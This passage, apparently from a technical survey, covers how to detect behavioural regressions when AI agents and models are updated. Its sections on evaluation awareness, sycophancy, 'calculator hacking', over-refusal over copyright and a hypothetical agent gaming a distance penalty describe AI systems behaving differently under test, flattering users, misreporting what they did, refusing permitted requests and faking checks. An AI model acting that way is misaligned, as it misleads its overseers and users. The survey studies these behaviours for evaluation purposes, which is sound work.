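| Framework | Random within groups | 4.2 | 9.6 (unlucky draw: 14.9) |
| Framework | Closest to average | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The main benefit is protection against drawing an unrepresentative subset. In one random draw of 12 tasks, the agent solved all 12, although its success rate on the whole suite was 43%. The subset closest to the average gave 42%. Most of the gain in typical accuracy comes from grouping tasks by past results, since picking tasks completely at random gives a typical error of 7.3 points for changes of model. With subsets of 30% of the tasks, using trajectories no longer improved the estimates for changes of framework.

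A 10% subset cut the number of tokens for six full runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million. But its estimates of the success rate were typically off by 4 points, and by as much as 9, so it can reveal only large drops. Ayyad and colleagues measured the error in each version's success rate, not in the difference between versions. The error in the difference might be smaller, because a subset that is slightly too easy for one version is often too easy for the other.

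The study also does not test whether a subset would include the tasks that got worse. If 12 of 200 tasks are negative flips, a random subset of 20 has a 27% chance of containing none of them. Picking the most typical tasks may make rare failures even harder to find, because it tends to leave out unusual requests. A developer can use a small subset for a quick check after each edit, but should run the full suite and check the required properties before a release.

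### Predicting which items will regress

A developer who could predict which tasks will have negative flips could use most of the runs on them. A behavioural distance could plausibly help, since a task has more opportunity to go wrong when the two versions behave very differently on it. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 for language models answering single questions.

They compared five pairs of successive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, plus a sixth pair with a much larger gap in ability. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some of their signals come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two models, including the KL divergence between their token probabilities and *likelihood drift*, which is how much more probable a given answer is under one model than under the other.

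Sheng and Lu tested whether each signal improved a prediction based on the new model's confidence alone. They scored predictions by the probability that a random negative flip ranks as riskier than a random item that stayed correct, so 0.5 is chance. Among items that the old model got right, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and the other signals rarely improved on it. On harder mathematics problems, likelihood drift and the divergence helped for three of the five main model pairs, and they also helped most often on code. No signal was best for every task or model pair, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

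The flips also included items that were not hard for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted flips with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro for the five main pairs, and 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The HumanEval results are rough because each pair had only 10 to 17 negative flips.

Prediction is harder in deployment, when nobody knows which of the old model's answers were right. Without that knowledge, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The scores for some comparisons between models fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, for example, the score for likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

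Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of three cases, a comparison signal caught 29% of the negative flips while confidence caught none, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no clear gain, because the old model also got wrong some questions that the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would first have to test the choice on separate data.

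These results concern single answers and may not hold for agents, but they are a reason not to assume that the tasks with the largest behavioural distance are the likely regressions. If a developer runs risky tasks more often, the overall success rate should still weight every task equally. Otherwise, the extra runs will make the new version look worse than it is.

### Many tests and ageing suites

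A suite of many tests often raises a false alarm even if each test rarely does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged agent fails at least one 64% of the time. AgentAssay fails the whole suite if any scenario fails, so it applies the *Holm–Bonferroni correction*, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of $m$ with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For five tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three limits are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the two smallest p-values count as regressions.

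Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it hard to prove that a particular task got worse. With 200 tasks, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00025. If the old version succeeded in all ten runs, the new one could succeed in at most one of ten to reach that level. It is more efficient to formally test the overall success rate and a few required properties, and to use single-task results to decide which episodes to read and rerun.

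Requiring a version to pass every test can block good versions. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it passes them all only 12% of the time, so a person has to review most releases. Developers often respond by allowing larger drops in performance, which makes the tests less useful.

Losses can also build up over many releases. If the test allows each version to score up to 2 points below the previous one, the score can fall 20 points over ten releases without any of them failing. Comparing every release with a fixed reference version, as well as with the previous release, prevents this.

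A frozen suite also becomes less useful over time. Developers who adjust prompts until the suite passes are partly fitting the agent to those tasks, and customers start to make requests that the suite does not cover. The difficulty of the tasks also changes between models. In the study by Ayyad and colleagues, the success rate on some suites rose from 10% with the earliest version to 42% with a later model. Groups based on old results then no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones, so the developer has to choose the subset again after a recent full run.

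Developers can keep some tasks out of everyday development to check whether the agent has been fitted to the rest. New tasks often come from failures that customers report. If the old agent succeeds on such a request 80% of the time, the reported failure may have been bad luck, and the same agent would probably succeed on the next attempt. Counting that failure against the old version would make almost any update look like an improvement. The developer should run both versions afresh on every new task and report these results separately until both have run the whole new suite.

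## What comparisons of real updates have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison of two releases of one model, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version made more formatting mistakes, which can stop a program from running even if the code itself is correct.

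Those tests used single questions, while more recent studies compare agents.

### Successive models in one harness

Badertdinov and Golubev ran successive Claude Opus and GPT models in the same generic harness. Each model attempted the same 110 programming tasks five times. Reasoning effort was high for Claude Opus and medium for GPT. The table gives averages for the Claude releases. The last column shows Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, also at high effort but with two runs per task.

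| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
| File reads with `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% |
| Test runs with quiet output | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.7% |

Opus 4.6 rarely used `sed -n`, a command that prints a chosen range of lines from a file, while Opus 4.7 used it for more than half of its file reads. File reads made up 32% of Opus 4.6's actions and 28% of Opus 4.7's, so a comparison by action category would have shown little of this change.

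The number of actions follows no such trend. It fell by 30% from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, then returned to its earlier level in Opus 5. Badertdinov and Golubev describe the newer models' traces as more compressed, which fits the GPT releases better than the Opus ones. The GPT average fell from 24.4 actions in GPT-5.4 to 24.2 in GPT-5.5 and 12.8 in GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same releases, the share of edits made through short Python scripts rose from 55% to 72%.

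Moving Opus 4.8 into Claude Code almost eliminated its use of `sed -n` but left the quiet test runs unchanged. How the agent reads files therefore depends heavily on the harness, while the quiet test runs seem to depend on the model. GPT-5.5 also kept part of its style when it moved to OpenAI's harness, Codex. In Codex, it made 31% of its edits with the dedicated editing tool, compared with 0.5% in the generic harness, but still made 55% through Python scripts.

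Reasoning effort can affect behaviour as much as a new release does. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest setting tested increased its actions from 24.2 to 43.4. For Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, going from low to the highest setting added 23 actions (95% interval 16.5 to 27.8), more than half of which were exploring and reading. The share of episodes in which the agent inspected its own changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%, but the number of test runs did not clearly change. If a release also changes the default effort, a developer could easily mistake the effect of the new setting for a change in the model.

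The tasks, harness and nominal effort were the same and each model ran repeatedly, so the differences between releases probably come from the models as their providers served them. However, "high" effort may not mean the same amount of thinking in Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Badertdinov and Golubev also give no intervals for the differences between releases. A jump from 7% to 59% is far too large to be chance on this many episodes, but the difference of 0.2 actions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be chance.

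Smaller updates are harder to distinguish from run-to-run variation. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned release on 58 tasks, with three runs per model, and counts the trajectories that contain each type of failure. The release's worst run had less step repetition than the base model's best, and more of its trajectories were free of any listed failure. Almost all other differences were no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. For example, weak verification appeared in 20.7% to 32.8% of the base model's trajectories, depending on the run.

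Three runs per version give limited evidence, even when the ranges don't overlap. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three lowest results in the same group. Two identical versions would therefore have non-overlapping ranges on one measure in ten, on average. The reduction in repetition may well be real despite this.

The success rates that providers publish with each release are less suitable for comparing versions, because they can come from different harnesses. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 38 models in their own harness. In 17 of the 66 cases with a published success rate, their result was clearly higher than the published one. If a newer version's model card reports a higher success rate than its predecessor's, the apparent gain may therefore partly reflect a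 better harness.

### A new harness around the same model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness, using the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

The model stayed the same, so these differences come from the harness or from run-to-run variation. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, so its evidence that costs rose is stronger than its evidence that the success rate didn't change. Changes to the code that connects to the model or manages its context were most often associated with worse results. Releases with many new features tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.44) and higher costs. The releases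 changed many things at once, so these correlations don't identify which change caused a drop.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues document specific cases of degradation, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Users often blame the model in such cases and may not know that the harness has changed. The five harnesses in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined how these updates change the text that the model receives. They ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, once each in an empty folder. Every release got the same user prompt, and a local server recorded its first request to the model. They compared the instructions and tool definitions in successive releases, ignoring details such as dates and version numbers.

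Only 29% of updates changed an instruction or a tool definition, but some of those changes were large. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for finding other tools, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Smaller edits could matter too. In 186 of the 493 recorded releases of Claude Code, the instructions forbade comments in code unless the user asked for them. A later version told the model to match the amount of commenting already in the code.

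Paixão and colleagues did not measure whether any of these changes affected what the agents did. An agent's behaviour can also change while its first request stays the same. For example, the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning after an idle hour would not have appeared in a first request. Developers can still compare the recorded requests to decide which releases to test most thoroughly.

### Stated and actual compliance

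A company that switches to another model usually keeps its agent's instructions and stored memories. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these are enough to keep the agent's behaviour the same. They gave three open-weight models the same role description, which told the agent to follow rules even under pressure, and the same invented memories of refusing to cut corners.

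The test used 96 multiple-choice decisions from 12 regulated domains. Each conversation had three turns:

1. The agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. It chose an option in a specific scenario.
3. It chose again after someone challenged its decision.

Kang and colleagues repeated this five times per decision under four conditions: with the files, with the same files in a fresh session, without the files, and with an added note that the agent's model had been updated but its values had not. They did 5,760 runs in total across three models. A separate language model scored the answers.

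All three models stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The table shows what they chose after the challenge. The last column is the change in compliance when the files were present.

| Model | Compliant choices, with files | Violations despite stated commitment | Effect of the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | 2.9% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 5.5% | +1.2 points |
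| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 6.2% | −0.2 points |

Asking the agents about their commitment would therefore have shown no difference between the models. But the question was very general, and asking about the specific rule in each scenario might have shown a difference.

Gemma complied more often than GLM by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2) and more often than DeepSeek by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). The interval for the difference between DeepSeek and GLM included zero. Rerunning the same model in a fresh session changed its compliance by less than one point. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek barely excludes zero, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for that difference is weak.

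The files had a clear effect only on Gemma, which complied least often of the three models without them and most often with them. The note about the model update had no significant effect on any model. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions that worked with the old model will work as well with the new one.

The three models were tested with the same files, decisions and sampling settings, so the clearest difference probably comes from the model. But every swap was between different companies' models, so the results provide little evidence about how much compliance changes in an ordinary version update. The agents also only picked answers and never called tools, so the study does not show what they would do in a live run.

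*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared releases within model families, again using single questions. The models judged 20 choices with no clearly right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each choice appeared both as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?".

Adding "right?" to a question raised agreement by 4 points in the earliest GPT models but lowered it by 28 in the latest. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Claude models and from +16 to −11 in Qwen models. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement was higher than for the neutral question in all 45 models. A test with only one of these words would therefore be misleading about how readily a model agrees with its users. Newer releases differ from older ones in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't show what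 caused the change.

Parikh also gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the project's documentation. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed them without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's harness and in all six in OpenCode's. The harness may have caused this difference, but with so few replies it could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18).

### Silent changes and manual checks

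Developers can also check an update by hand. For *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) sent 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. The prompts included strict requirements, such as returning only code or valid JSON. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata.

Such differences can break a program that reads the model's output, so even a small check can be useful, but it cannot show how often the differences occur or what caused them. The web interface does not show the exact model version or settings, and the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but a function it wrote the next day failed one. Chishti and colleagues suggest an unannounced change in the provider's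 infrastructure as the cause, although ordinary run-to-run variation could also explain it.

Unannounced changes in behaviour do occur. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on faults in the summer of 2025, which included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, which the provider can assign to a newer version at any time.

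According to the same paper, the 2023 study of GPT models also repeated its questions with the same version. The answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so not every changed answer came from an update.

### Trajectory length and the order of work

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to whether an update helped. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks, with one run per task. Every agent's failed episodes were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful episodes were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for the failures.

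An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a strong agent solves an easy task in 20 steps and a medium one in 40, but fails a hard one after 60. A weak agent solves the easy task in 16 steps, but fails the medium one after 34 and the hard one after 50. Both agents' failures are longer than their successes because harder tasks take more steps. On the medium task, however, the strong agent succeeds by taking more steps than the weak one.

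Opus 5 took 14 more actions than Opus 4.8, but this difference does not show whether the newer model worked better or less efficiently. A developer can compare how many steps two versions take on the same tasks, but also has to look at what the extra steps did.

The order of work was more consistently related to success. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing and other validation also tended to solve more (0.50).

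How long an agent read before it started editing changed little with the size of the required fix. One agent based on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while one based on Claude 4 Sonnet usually read for nine or ten steps first. So if a new version starts editing much earlier, a different mix of small and large fixes is unlikely to be the reason.

The correlations don't prove that reading first causes success, because stronger models may read more first and solve more tasks for other reasons. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. With only one run per task, the study can't separate stable differences on a particular task from run-to-run variation.

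Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the influence of the model with that of the harness. Two agents with the same recent Claude model in different harnesses had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for two agents with different models in the same harness. The harness changed which tools the agents used but had little effect on the number of validation steps, which averaged 18.2 in one harness and 20.0 in another. This fits the results for Opus 4.8, which kept its quiet test runs but changed how it read files.

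Gupta and colleagues measured how far the agent's code was from a correct fix at each step. This distance is the share of the closest known fix that is still missing from the code. If the fix has four lines and the agent has written three, the distance is 0.25. If the agent then removes two of those lines, the distance rises to 0.75. *Backtracking* is the current distance minus the smallest distance so far, which is 0.5 in this example.

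Each model ran five times on every task. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate on SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047, compared with 0.014 for Opus. On Deep-SWE, a set of larger programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also had equal success rates and almost no backtracking. GPT-5.6 Sol typically got halfway to the fix 41% of the way through the episode, compared with 69% for Grok 4.7.

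These comparisons are between different companies' models, and the harness was not the same for all of them. Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to make a certain number of tool calls but told Gemini and Grok models to use tools as much as possible, so some of the difference in how the models worked may come from the prompt. The measured distance to a correct fix also depends on which correct fixes the researchers had collected, so an agent working towards a fix they had not collected can seem to make no progress.

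## What behavioural measures miss

The studies of real updates found many changes in how agents work, but few measured how much those changes would harm a user. A behavioural distance doesn't measure this either.

### Severity

A measure that checks only whether calls match exactly counts a wrong refund amount and a reworded message equally. Suppose one update makes the refund agent pay €400 instead of €40 in one episode out of 200, and another makes it write "Hello" instead of "Hi" in every episode. The average distance is 200 times larger for the greeting change than for the refund error.

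One remedy is to weight each change by the harm it does. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) calculate the expected cost of failures as $\sum_k p_k L_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of failure type $k$ per request and $L_k$ is the damage it causes. If the company counts its own loss of €360 per overpayment, overpayments cost an average of €1.80 per request and the greeting costs nothing.

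Some harms, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, have no defensible price. For these, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability, and savings elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it. A release that saves €1 per request would still fail if it leaked customers' data more often than the limit allows.

The result depends on who chooses the prices and limits. A wrongly refused €40 refund looks like a gain on the company's own books, but Abbas and colleagues would count the damage to everyone affected. They would not count the full €360 overpayment as damage, because the customer gains what the company loses, but they would count the time people spend correcting the mistake. They also argue that the company should not set the prices and limits alone, since low prices and loose limits make more releases look acceptable. Regulators, independent auditors or the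 people who bear the risk could take part, and the company should publish its reasons. Abbas and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework on a deployed system.

### Rare failures and untested tasks

If an agent skips the policy check with probability $p$, the chance that it never does so in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the rate,

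$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 episodes, this gives the limit of about 1% used in the release test. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still skip the check 100 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes.

The limit assumes 300 separate tasks, not ten runs on each of 30, and it applies only to the kinds of task the developer sampled. If the suite has no orders paid for with gift cards, the 300 episodes provide no evidence about behaviour on such orders. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) makes this explicit by defining two policies as equivalent only relative to a chosen set of tests.

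Targeted tasks make better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose 2% of requests do not qualify for a refund, and a skipped check does harm only on those requests. A random sample of 300 requests contains about six of them. If the developer tests 300 non-qualifying requests and finds no skipped check, the rate among them is below about 1%, so harmful skips affect less than about 0.02% of all requests.

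People or programs create adversarial tasks by searching for requests that make the agent fail. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. However, the failure rate on these tasks is a poor guide to how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen for causing failures.

### The same actions for different reasons

The old version of a refund agent might refuse late returns by comparing the order date with the policy, while the new version has learned to refuse orders with six-digit numbers, because recent orders have seven digits. Both versions refuse the same requests until the company changes its numbering, and then the new version starts refusing valid refunds.

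*SIFT* (2026) proves that more tests of the same kind can't solve this problem. If two mechanisms respond identically to every test in a set, any score computed from those responses is the same for both. A different kind of test could separate them, such as changing the order number while keeping the date fixed, but the developer would have to guess which cue the agent uses. Asking the agent is unreliable, since agents that state the same commitment can act differently.

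*Model diffing* compares what happens inside two models, so it can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. One tool for this is a *crosscoder*, which describes both models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, with one shared list of features:

$$x^A \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations on the same text, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions that represent it in each model. The crosscoder allows only a few features to be active at once, which encourages each to represent something recognisable. If $d_i^B$ is close to zero, feature $i$ appears to belong only to model A.

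Training a crosscoder favours shared features, because they reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda instead, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.

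A second comparison found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that the researchers had not known about and that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

Most features that seemed exclusive to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates to check. The results also varied with the random seed. All three training runs with the same settings found the Communist Party feature, but only two found an American exceptionalism feature in Llama.

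The method may work less well for successive versions of one model. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

Some apparent differences also come from the crosscoder itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. A simulation with known features reproduced this gap when the crosscoder had 1,024 slots for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 slots for 450.

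Diffing activations requires access to both models' weights, which providers of closed models don't release. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied what developers can find from outputs alone. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users, and a language model described how each pair of replies differed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which they checked on 500 other prompts. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found an undocumented change in format. The share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

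The same method failed on a Gemma model that its developers had fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. Few of the prompts made this assumption relevant, and the model's responses never stated it. A second output-based method missed it too. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

### Tests and ordinary use

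A version may also act differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose the new refund agent always checks the policy when it suspects a test and does so 80% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test episodes and 5% of real ones, it checks the policy in 98% of test episodes but only 81% of real ones. An old version that checks the policy in 98% of both would get the same test result.

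The ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of three commercial model families, the newest release scored highest, so an update may make the agent better at recognising the tests used to compare it with its predecessor. However, the researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or how often they act on it.

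A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that each of six open models had an internal signal that partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19. A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. The low correlation could also mean that the internal signal reflects the style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

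Evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But an obviously harmful request could cause both the stated awareness and the refusal.

Experiments that intervene on the model give better evidence of cause. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes one in which removing reasoning about tests could increase covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which changing the internal signal altered safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

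Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a formatting tag common in alignment tests only slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models. Developers therefore can't assume that the effect is large or that it is absent, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

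More realistic tests can reduce the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test episodes with real coding sessions by the institute's staff. The comparison helps separate clues in the test environment, which developers can remove, from clues in the task. Some task clues may be unavoidable, because a high-stakes task that nobody currently gives to models could reasonably count as evidence of a test.

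### Forecasts from past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then estimated how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the rates after release.

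They also tested forecasts from adversarial prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour. In categories that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the adversarial prompts. Across all categories with changes that large, replay was right 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, replay forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, largely because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system.

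The replayed conversations looked more like ordinary use than the standard tests did. When GPT-5.2 classified complete transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions. When the imitating model had no extra information, a model asked which of two sessions was real chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the imitating model could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

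Replay still misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities or tools that only the new version has.

### Effects that build up slowly

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

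OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no release evaluation tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

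*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that quotes OpenAI's first statement, reports that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions evolve over time. One overly supportive reply may do little harm, but months of them could affect how a user makes decisions. A distance between single episodes can't measure that cumulative effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could hypothetically have flagged the change, but someone would still have had to recognise it as harmful.

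In response, OpenAI added evaluations for sycophancy, gave testers' impressions more weight and began treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Developers can detect slow effects by randomly assigning each user to one version, keeping the assignment fixed for weeks and comparing the two groups' outcomes. For the refund agent, this could show whether customers whose requests are always granted start making more false claims.

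### Averages and direction

Opposite changes in different groups of customers can cancel out, just as gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. If a new version of a refund agent approves fewer borderline requests from new customers and more from long-standing ones, the overall approval rate can stay the same.

The remedy is to choose the groups in advance and test each separately. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes this for updates to large models and recommends basing the tolerated loss on its practical consequences rather than on measurement uncertainty. The proposal does not yet have results. Testing by group takes more data. For example, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every one of ten groups takes about 530 failure-free episodes in each group.

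Even within one group, a symmetric distance does not show which version is better, because an update and its reversal get the same value. Abbas and colleagues propose a drift measure with the same limitation, the share of requests on which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, handing the case to a person or authorising a payment. They point out that some of these changes may be improvements. The measure also does not count a change from authorising €40 to authorising €400, because the type of outcome is the same.

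### Training against the measure

Developers may want to limit side effects by training the new version to stay close to the old one. This can work, but the training also rewards changes that the distance does not measure. Suppose the developer rewards the refund agent for finishing quickly and penalises any change in its sequence of tool names. The agent could learn to call the policy tool with an empty query and pay the refund without reading the result. The sequence would still be L P R M and the distance 0, but the agent would no longer be checking the policy.

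OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Its small trials with users also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and how they used the model. A good trial result therefore partly reflected the training's success in raising the ratings, which made it weaker evidence that the model had become more helpful.

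Training a model not to mention tests might not stop it from recognising them and acting differently. A very small behavioural distance between versions may also be undesirable, because the new version would keep the old one's mistakes.

Developers who train an agent on a behavioural distance should make the final comparison with tasks and a representation that the training did not use. For example, if they penalised changes in tool names during training, they could compare exact calls and database records on new tasks.
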